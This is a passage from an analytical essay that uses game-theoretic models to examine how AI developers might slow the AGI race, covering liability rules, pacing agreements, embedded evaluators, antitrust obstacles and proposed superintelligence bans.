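Such a promise can benefit the company that makes it. In the example with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, B got 0.3 by staying in the race and losing. If B credibly withdrew, A would have no rival and would choose total safety, which would be worth 0.5 to B and 1 to A. But if a third developer was as close to A as B had been, B's withdrawal would change nothing. A would also have to believe that B would not return to the race while A took its time over safety.

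Developers who are level with each other have the opposite difficulty. Both would benefit if one stepped aside, but each would rather it was the other. A clear trigger could settle who stops, but the Charter says only that a typical condition might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. It does not specify who would estimate that chance or decide whether a rival was safety-conscious enough. If both A and B had a better-than-even chance, each could expect the other to stop. Companies also tend to trust their own precautions more than a competitor's, so few rivals might qualify as safety-conscious.

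Nobody seems to have publicly specified the trigger more precisely since then. It is also unclear whether the promise still holds. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, appears to count it among the commitments that survived. In April 2026, Sam Altman published new principles for the company, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes as more concerned with the present than the Charter was. According to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, the new document does not mention stepping aside for a rival. This omission does not amount to withdrawing the promise, but a competitor would be unwise to rely on it.

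Another arrangement that depended on AGI appears to have ended that month. Willison (2026), a blog post, traces a clause under which Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI was achieved. The clause would have changed what reaching AGI was worth to Microsoft, but it too required someone to decide when AGI had been achieved.

Aligned AI makes it easier to help a rival in one respect, because B no longer has to worry that A's system will escape control. But B still has to worry about what A will do with the system. B would be helping to give A the power that makes rivals fear each other, so before agreeing, it would have good reason to ask for a share of the profits or a say in how A uses its AI.

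Rivals might also help each other while both stay in business. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a broker through which labs would share computing power and data. Sharing would speed up progress, so the labs would pay fees that together matched the cost of the added risk. "Pigouvian" refers to the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities that harm outsiders. A lab that bypassed the broker would risk losing access to future deals. The proposal relies on direct deals between labs being expensive to negotiate and check, and the broker would have to start before progress became too fast. The fees could compensate for some harms, such as fraud, but not for human extinction.

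Gan studies the extreme case, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. In his model, no lab can then get ahead, and each bears all the danger its own research adds, so they slow to the pace that is best for them jointly. He acknowledges that real releases are late and incomplete, and that they reach foreign rivals. His model assumes the danger is misalignment. If the main danger is misuse of aligned AI, publishing everything could make it worse by giving criminals the labs' knowledge.

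### Fewer developers

In the 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms take less risk when there are fewer of them, because each has fewer rivals to beat and puts more of its resources into safety. Dziuda, one of the three researchers, suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities. The paper claims only that consolidation can help in some environments.

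According to UChicago Harris, adding a government-backed project that put safety ahead of speed could lead private firms to be more cautious. This would avoid some of the drawbacks of mergers, but only if the government kept to its priorities when the project fell behind.

If Polborn is right that two players are usually the worst case, a merger that reduced three developers to two could be dangerous, because it would make each of them more reckless. The predictions of his model and the Chicago model agree only for a merger of the last two developers, which would end the race.

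The objection about power is also most serious for that last step. A single project would put a few people in charge of the most capable AI in the world. No other company would have a comparable system against which to test the project's claims. Employees who objected to a decision could not leave for a rival, and customers could not switch to one. If the government ran the project, it would also be supervising itself. Outside evaluators could replace some of these checks, but the project could ignore them more easily because it would have no competitor to lose business to.

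Whether merging is worthwhile depends on how much danger comes from the race and how much comes from the winner. Suppose a race between A and B carries a 40% risk of disaster, and a merged project carries 10% but adds a chance that its leaders abuse their power, which would be equally bad. The merger is then worthwhile if that added chance is below 33%.

Now suppose that both companies' AI is aligned, which leaves a 15% risk from theft and misuse in the race and 5% in the merged project. The merger would be justified only if it added less than about an 11% chance of abuse. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why alignment weakens the case for consolidation. Alignment removes some of the risk that a merger would reduce, without reducing the risk of abuse that a merger would add. An obedient system might even make abuse easier, because the merged project's leaders would need fewer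 people to carry out their orders.

### Making the developer pay

Liability makes a disaster more expensive for whoever causes it. In Tan's model, a loss that both players share does not deter either of them from deploying first, but a private liability does, because only the player that deploys has to pay it.

In the example where a disaster costs each player 100, liability has this effect:

| Liability if a disaster happens | Going first is better if AGI is worth more than |
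|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 100 | 37.5 |
| 200 | 62.5 |

With a liability of 200, a player goes first only if AGI is worth enough to justify the combined risk to both players. Tan calls this the *double liability rule* because 200 is twice what either player would lose. A liability of 100 would make a player consider its own expected loss, but not its rival's.

The rule leaves out the public's losses. If the public would also lose 1,000 in a disaster, the liability would have to be 1,200. A developer must be liable for the whole loss, including the part it would suffer itself, because that part doesn't deter it from going first.

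No company could pay for the largest disasters, such as a pandemic that cost trillions of dollars. Askell and colleagues point out that a company may give too little weight to catastrophes if it cannot lose more than it can pay. If A could pay only 50, a liability of 200 would deter it no more than a liability of 50 would. Liability also could not be enforced after a disaster that destroyed the legal system or killed everyone.

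Tan therefore wants developers to put up money before they deploy, through an independent account or a catastrophe bond. A developer that deployed without an independent safety certificate would lose the money, whether or not a disaster followed. He argues that this would help prevent even the worst disasters, because the same alignment failures cause both survivable and unsurvivable ones.

He accepts that no developer could post twice the cost of global ruin, but his proposal may not require that much. His equations assume that a developer pays only after a disaster, which has a 20% chance in the example. If a developer were certain to lose its deposit for deploying without a certificate, a deposit of 40 would deter it as much as a liability of 200. The arrangement would then depend heavily on the certifier, since a developer with a certificate would lose nothing by going first.

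Liability and prize-sharing can also reinforce each other. If the loser received 20% of the prize, a liability of 100 would have the same effect as one of 200 without sharing. Tan recommends combining them because a developer might accept even a very large fine in exchange for lasting dominance. Askell and colleagues similarly expect liability to do little if a single system could put its owner years ahead.

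Tan's liability makes a developer pay only if its AI turns out to be misaligned, so taken literally it has no effect when AI is aligned. But the calculation is the same if the 20% is the chance that someone steals or misuses an obedient system. Liability may even suit misuse better than misalignment, since the company, its victims and the courts would still exist after most cases of misuse. Responsibility is difficult to prove, however, because when a criminal uses A's model, a court has to decide how much of the harm A should have prevented. Harms that build up across many companies, such as a loss of trust in what people read online, are even harder to assign to any one of them.

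### When sanctions help

Punishing unsafe conduct does not always help, even if the punishment works. In the race simulated by Han and colleagues, it helps only if developers would gain from everyone being safe but would not become safe on their own.

Suppose the prize is close and Unsafe development is one and a half times as fast as Safe development. A sanction strong enough to make everyone choose Safe would change a developer's average earnings as follows, measured in prizes per round at normal speed:

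| Chance that Unsafe development ends in a setback | Without the sanction | With the sanction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.675 (both Unsafe) | 0.5 (both Safe) |
| 50% | 0.375 (both Unsafe) | 0.5 (both Safe) |
| 90% | 0.5 (both Safe) | 0.5 (both Safe) |

When the risk of failure is 50%, the sanction raises earnings by a third. At 90%, it achieves nothing because developers already avoid the risk. At 10%, it cuts earnings by about a quarter because it slows down work that would rarely have failed.

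The sanction also has to take away part of the prize. Inspectors in the game can take only one round's revenue, which hardly matters to a developer about to win a much larger prize. At a 50% risk, a regulator would have to take more than 56% of an Unsafe winner's prize for Safe play to spread. An ordinary fine might therefore change how a company handles a routine product but not how it behaves close to a breakthrough.

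These earnings leave out harm to outsiders. That omission matters for aligned AI, which may help criminals even if it rarely causes its developer a setback. In the 10% case, the two Unsafe developers together earn 0.35 more than two Safe ones. The sanction would be worthwhile if their haste caused outsiders an expected loss of more than 0.35.

Companies can also try to set and enforce standards themselves. Askell and colleagues compare the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects nuclear plants. People generally consider the institute more successful, perhaps because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the institute's programme and impose serious penalties.

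## Agreeing on a slower pace

Sharing profits, merging and liability all leave developers free to go as fast as they like. A and B could also promise each other to wait. In a single prisoner's dilemma, neither would have a reason to keep that promise. But A and B face the same choice with every new model, so if A breaks the promise on one model, B can punish it on the next.

### When a promise to wait holds

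Suppose the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma apply in every round. Each developer gets 3 if both wait and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A and B promise to wait, and each will race in every later round if it catches the other racing.

Let *δ* (delta) be how much a developer values a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. If A keeps its promise, it gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − *δ*) altogether. If A cheats, it gets 5 once and 1 from then on, which is worth 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Keeping the promise is at least as good if

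3 ≥ 5(1 − *δ*) + *δ*, which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 1/2.

Both sides will therefore keep the promise if each values the next round at least half as much as the present one. Most companies would easily meet that condition if a round lasted a month.

This assumes that B notices the cheating after one round. If B takes *k* rounds to notice, A gets 5 in each of them, and the condition becomes *δ*ᵏ ≥ 1/2.

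| Rounds before B notices | Lowest *δ* at which the promise holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.92 |

*δ* can be low because a developer is impatient or because the contest may end before a future payoff arrives. Suppose A discounts payoffs by 1% for each month of delay and sees a 20% chance each month that an outside event will end its contest with B. Then *δ* is 0.99 × 0.8, or about 0.79. A would keep its promise if B could spot cheating within two months, but not if B needed four.

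A is less likely to keep its promise if cheating can end the contest. Let *q* be the chance that A gains a permanent lead before B notices. With that lead, A keeps getting 5 and B's retaliation no longer matters. If B notices after one round, the condition becomes *δ*(1 − *q*) ≥ 1/2. With a *δ* of 0.9, A keeps its promise as long as *q* is below 44%. If B needs four rounds, the limit falls to 24%. If *q* is above one half, A cheats however patient it is.

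Two developers could therefore keep a promise to slow down for years, then break it as they approached systems that can build their own successors, which is when slowing down would matter most. If both expect this, the promise may fail earlier, because neither gains much by holding back in one round if it expects the other to cheat in the next.

The forgiveness that Askell and colleagues recommend after an apparent breach weakens the deterrent. If B races for only two rounds and then goes back to waiting, *δ* has to be at least 0.62 to deter A, and a single round of racing never deters A unless A values the future as highly as the present. Retaliation also puts the public at risk, because racing makes B's next model more dangerous. A fine would punish A without adding that risk, but B has no power to impose one.

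### From a letter to a plan

In June 2026, there was still no mechanism for a joint slowdown. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development and planned to help build the systems that a credible slowdown would need. OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules.

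By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the American government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories believed that no single lab could risk slowing down alone. In the petition, they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

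The petition is better evidence that competition traps developers than most statements by executives, because the employees who signed it see the pressure from inside and have less to gain from a flattering story. Matthew Barnett looked for efforts to slow progress internationally in 2025 and found none. The petition resembles such an effort, but he asked whether companies would lobby for these measures, and employees don't decide what their company lobbies for.

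On September 12, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which sets out three steps. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies that might take part, describes them in detail:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent assessors work inside each company with access like an employee's. They check whether it follows its safety rules, and they report incidents as they happen.
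- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits. A model that could break into software on its own, for example, might have to pass set alignment tests before its developer could train it further or release it. The limits could also cover how much computing power goes into training and how far AI may help to improve AI.
- **Global coordination.** Governments extend the limits to countries that are not democracies, with inspections to verify that everyone complies.

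Anthropic committed on its own to the first step, admitting evaluators. Any company can do this without a deal with its competitors. The other two steps require such a deal, and they are the ones that would change what A can expect from B.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed agreement the same day, according to Huamani. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says more precisely that they endorsed "variations" of the proposal. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. His position amounts to denying that competition traps developers, since a company that can delay a model on its own doesn't need its rivals to agree.

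None of the endorsers said how much computing power a company should forgo, for how long, or what would count as breaking the agreement. In the repeated game, A and B both know exactly what waiting means. Without a shared definition, B can't tell whether A has cheated, and A may sincerely believe that it hasn't.

### Evaluators inside the company

In October, six employees of the evaluation group METR received office space and company computers at Anthropic, along with roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

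Publication was the hard part of the negotiation. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about any limits on access. Under the terms Anthropic announced, it cannot veto METR's findings but can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

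METR is the only evaluator in the highest of the three tiers in Anthropic's scheme. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without Anthropic's approval but don't get the access an employee has. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in the lowest tier, reviews the chemical and biological weapons section of Anthropic's risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

Evaluators can help sustain an agreement on pace mainly by shortening the delay before rivals learn of a breach. If outsiders would need four months to discover a forbidden training run and an on-site evaluator would notice it within one, the lowest *δ* at which the agreement can hold falls from 0.84 to 0.5.

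Evaluators can also report that a company is keeping to a limit without revealing how close it is to a breakthrough. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic regards details of its computing power and training as too commercially sensitive to publish. An agreement to limit training would depend on those details, which an evaluator could check privately. Private checks would also avoid a danger in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which two developers take more risk when they discover they are level.

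Placing evaluators in only one company, A, helps much less than placing them in every company. A's competitor, B, can be more confident that A is waiting, but A learns nothing about B. In a stag hunt, where B prefers to wait if A does, that confidence may be enough for B to wait. In a prisoner's dilemma, where B does better by racing whatever A does, B would instead conclude that it can safely race.

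Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs uses the same comparison to criticize the arrangement in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He says large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure, while six people at a frontier lab will spend most of their time keeping up with what they are sent, though he would still rather have six than none.

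The number of evaluators may matter less for policing a limit on pace than for a general audit. A large training run is hard to hide from six people with employee access. They would find it much harder to tell whether researchers were quietly using a new model to improve the next one. Bank examiners also answer to a regulator the bank did not choose, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own evaluators. Evaluators who depend on a company's invitation have some reason to soften their criticism.

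### A waiting period between models

Amodei's second essay, on November 30, turned from what companies could do to what a law should require. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives his five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

1. Developers must assess the risks of a new frontier model before they start training it or using it internally, as well as before they release it. They must also disclose serious incidents.
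2. A government agency, or an outside body that it authorises, tests and audits models and can block their training, internal use or release if the risk to society is unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators get employee-like access.
4. A developer must wait about 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable new model to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency can extend the wait.
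5. Models that reach a given level of capability must meet matching standards of safety and security, and the authorities can stop the training or deployment of any that don't.

The fourth principle, a brake on recursive self-improvement, is the most unusual. It calls for a wait that gives people time to study a new model before that model shapes its successor. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares this wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

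Anthropic is trying out a shorter version of this rule on itself, with a 14-day wait. During that time, researchers may still use the new model for safety and security work once the company has confirmed that internal use is safe.

How much such a wait slows progress depends on how long the rest of the work takes. Suppose a developer can't begin its next model until the wait is over, and then needs a fixed number of days to build it:

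| Days needed to build the next model | Models per year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 73 | 19 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

At a pace of one model every six months, a 14-day wait changes very little. It starts to matter once AI does most of the development work and people are the slowest part of the process. A 90-day wait would limit a developer to about four generations a year, however fast the AI became. The rule would therefore slow developers only a little now and much more in the situation that worries Amodei, which makes it easier to accept than a limit that slows them substantially right away.

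The table probably overstates the effect, because a developer could use the previous model to keep working on the next one during the wait. The developer might also release many improvements that are each too small to trigger a wait.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks the proposed waits are too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project raise a more fundamental objection, also reported by Common Dreams. They argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose, so a regulator that judges models one at a time will end up approving dangerous ones. Companies would then carry on as before "with a stamp of approval".

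Westover and Sheffield's argument counts most against the second and fifth principles, which depend on tests. A fixed wait applies whatever the tests find, but it only provides time, and people who don't know what to look for may learn little in 90 days. They would have a better chance of learning something from aligned AI than Westover and Sheffield fear, because a model that isn't trying to deceive its testers is easier to study. They could use the time to work out what criminals might do with the model and warn those who would have to defend against them.

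### Does Anthropic want such a law?

Barnett's test applies here too. Amodei has promised to make passing as much of the five principles as possible one of his top priorities. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, says he agrees with many of the principles but judges Anthropic by its lobbying. He points out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft in October, which would have overridden some state AI laws and kept the government from blocking dangerous models unless they threatened imminent catastrophe. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws, and he proposes checking this by writing the bill that the essay describes and seeing whether the company supports it.

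The October draft is hard to reconcile with the essay. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei saying that a federal law should set minimum requirements that states can exceed in most areas, and that it should leave existing liability unchanged. Either the company changed its mind within weeks, or its lobbyists and its chief executive want different things, or Bullock is right about what the company wants.

Anthropic's record on state legislation is better than Bullock's summary suggests. It backed bills in California, New York and Illinois that require transparency from developers, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. But a transparency law doesn't slow anyone down much, so supporting one is weak evidence that a company would accept a slower pace for everyone. So far, Anthropic has passed Barnett's test in its essays but not in its federal lobbying.

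### Why rivals cannot simply sign

Competition law exists to stop companies from agreeing not to compete, and a pacing agreement is one such agreement. The promise between A and B also holds under the same conditions as a price-fixing cartel: the members expect to deal with each other for a long time, can detect cheating quickly, and can credibly threaten to retaliate. Anything that makes a safety agreement more reliable will therefore make it look more like a cartel to investigators.

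Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition. Its examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", and a joint cap on training seems to fit that description closely. The article allows an exception for agreements that promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, go no further than necessary and leave substantial competition in place. A cap fits this exception awkwardly, because most of the benefit would go to people who might otherwise suffer from misuse or accidents, whether or not they are customers. Companies could still argue that slower development eventually leads to better products.

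Section 1 of the American Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade, which the courts read as unreasonable restraints. Holland & Knight explain that the outcome depends on which of two tests a court applies. Some agreements, including those that fix prices or do nothing except restrict output, are illegal *per se*, meaning that the court doesn't consider their effects or motives. For others, the court uses the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. If A and B agree only to slow down, a court may treat this as a plain restriction of output, and a safety argument is unlikely to change the result. They face much less legal risk if they jointly fund safety research and each decides its own timetable, but the pressure to race remains because neither has agreed to slow down.

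Even the rule of reason may not protect an agreement to slow down. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this case arguably stops courts from weighing safety benefits against a loss of competition.

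On September 18, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim the companies illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

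The plaintiffs have to show that an agreement existed, and it isn't obvious that chief executives made one by praising the same essay on the same day. Google released several new models that autumn, which makes an agreement less plausible. But even if the suit fails, it may discourage companies from publicly endorsing a slower pace, because any endorsement could be used as evidence.

### What American officials have offered

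Amodei expected this problem, and in his September essay he asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI disagreed that a waiver was needed. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and could do so under existing law, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

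Lehane and Amodei may have had different conversations in mind. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice said that companies sharing technical information about cyber threats are unlikely to break antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests the same reasoning could cover warnings about a model's weaknesses, reports of incidents and defensive techniques. It is much less likely to cover discussions of release dates, investment in training or the pace of innovation. Lehane could therefore be right that companies may discuss safety, and Amodei could be right that they can't agree to slow down without help.

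Officials have been more welcoming to the first kind of cooperation than to the second. Stanley Woodward, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in September that the government was considering updating the 2014 statement for AI and that any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting. None had yet asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October 7, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. This is roughly the kind of lobbying Barnett had in mind, though a company may also have other reasons to want permission to talk to its rivals.

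A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would create a narrow exemption letting AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal from them. A and B could use it to warn each other about a dangerous flaw, but it doesn't appear to cover a promise to wait.

When the Chamber asked its panel of antitrust specialists in November, most opposed a formal exemption but would have welcomed official guidance, perhaps through letters in which the Justice Department reviews a specific plan in advance. One member pointed to industries' long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Such guidance would have limited value for a pacing agreement, because companies would learn whom the agencies intend to prosecute, but subscribers could still sue.

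According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the two agencies are also rewriting their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The Justice Department's newest statement on AI, a nine-page memo of December 3, deals mainly with how companies should comply with existing law. In it, the department says it will not act as a "general regulator" of AI (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*).

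### Would limits protect the companies in front?

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He thinks they want barriers to shield them from challengers. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, called Amodei's proposal the latest attempt by Silicon Valley incumbents to shape the rules, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

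The suspicion is reasonable, and it is almost reason enough to reject a private agreement. If A and B set the limits themselves, they can choose limits that suit them. They might agree to hold back the models that cost the most and earn the least, or write safety standards that only a company of their size can meet. They would also decide whether a newcomer had complied.

A rule made by an independent body removes that problem, because A and B no longer have to agree on anything. Each obeys the law, knowing that the other must too. Even the subscribers who are suing do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House to regulate AI, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). One member of the Chamber's panel argued that regulation in advance was a better policy than any exemption, because the developers had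 shown that their own incentives were inadequate.

The companies can still influence the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would have the power to shut it down. He argues that designing rules for companies with many lawyers will let those companies write them.

Whether a law would favour incumbents depends on what it requires. Paperwork and audits cost a small company more in proportion to its size. Anthropic tried to avoid this in the framework it published in June, which would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

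A limit on speed, by contrast, mostly helps whoever is behind. If A must wait 90 days between generations and a small challenger doesn't have to, the challenger catches up. A pace limit is therefore a poor way for incumbents to protect their lead, at least until the challenger crosses the threshold and has to wait as well. The exemption for smaller companies is also why the thresholds can't stay fixed. Anthropic expects the computing power needed for a dangerous model to fall, so an exempt company could eventually build one.

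The EU's antitrust chief says that competition in AI mitigates risk, but has also raised the need to regulate AI companies, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Competition may reduce the danger that one developer becomes too powerful, even if it makes all of them less careful.

### Developers and governments outside the agreement

An agreement among American companies leaves out their Chinese competitors, which Amodei puts six to twelve months behind. Even so, the American companies could slow down moderately for quite a while before the United States lost its lead. If both sides had been advancing equally fast and the American companies dropped to half speed while the Chinese ones kept going, a six-month lead would last a year and a twelve-month lead two years. At 80% of full speed, the same leads would last two and a half years and five years.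 Chinese companies might also slow down if they had fewer American advances to copy, though Carl Shulman and Larks debated this without settling how much.

Amodei once argued that even a substantial slowdown was untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going. He still says they must not build powerful AI first, but he now thinks the lead over them is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. To extend that lead, he supports three bills in Congress that would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

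These measures are in tension with his third step, because inspections need China's consent and export controls slow China without it. If China expects the gap to widen, it is in the same position as B in the worked example of the commitment problem, which acted because it expected to be too weak later. China would then have reason to ask what it gets in return for letting inspectors in. If the controls make China more willing to bargain, the two policies could still work together, but nobody has shown that they would.

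Open-weight developers pose a separate difficulty because they publish a model's trained parameters, which anyone can then download and run. A developer can promise to wait before using its own model for research, but it can't promise that strangers with a copy will wait. An authority also can't extend the wait or withdraw the model once it is public, so any limit would have to apply before publication. If a holdout publishes a model as capable as the one A is keeping back, A's restraint no longer protects the public much from misuse.

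The American government has not wanted to impose limits even on its own companies. According to the Associated Press, President Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI, a few days after saying that the country would not be "putting on brakes". Smalley describes a backlash against this hands-off approach from the public and some Republican lawmakers. For now, though, the approach blocks most of what Amodei proposes, because the government would have to permit his second step, conduct the diplomacy for his third and sign on to his five principles.

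After Trump's September summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, with the next exchange due by November, Reuters reported. Washington calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing's statement calls it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, which matters if states are ready to sabotage each other's projects. It would not reveal a secret training run. In terms of the repeated game, the two governments have begun to communicate but have promised nothing about pace and have no way to detect a breach. Fearon's point about states also applies, because no court can enforce a deal between them.

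### Banning superintelligence instead

Some critics think an agreement to go slower doesn't go far enough. Senator Bernie Sanders argues that someone racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes, not just ease off the accelerator. In September, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, it would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause the development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal regulations are in place.

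Campaigners at ControlAI object to the whole approach of testing models before release. In *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, Amadori replied to Amodei's June essay that powerful AI becomes dangerous when someone develops it, not when they deploy it, and that only global restrictions on development would be enough. The five principles of November partly address this objection because they cover training and internal use, but they would still let a developer build superintelligence if it passed every test along the way.

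Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons include the danger from authoritarian states and the benefits of AI. He also believes that people can build AI safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. People should prefer pacing if they share that belief and a ban if they don't, so to that extent the dispute is more about the size of the risk than about competition.

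But whatever one's view of alignment, a ban that everybody obeyed would remove a reason to race that a waiting period leaves in place. A waiting period gives developers time to make superintelligence obedient, but whoever owned it first might still dominate everyone else. Rivals who fear that outcome have as much reason to race under a 90-day rule as without one.

A pause on all large training runs would make cheating more tempting, because a developer that secretly carried on would have no competitor close behind. The chance of a decisive lead, *q*, would rise, so quick detection would matter more. A pause might also make cheating quicker to detect, since inspectors would only have to establish that a run was taking place. Under a pacing rule, they also have to find out what a company is doing with a model it is allowed to have.

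The permanent part of the ban is harder to police. Nobody can measure in advance whether a planned model will surpass human abilities, so a regulator would have to base the limit on something measurable, such as computing power, and adjust it as methods improved. An act of Congress also binds only those subject to American law. Unless other governments passed something similar, the United States would wait alone and receive the payoff of 0 that A received in the first table.
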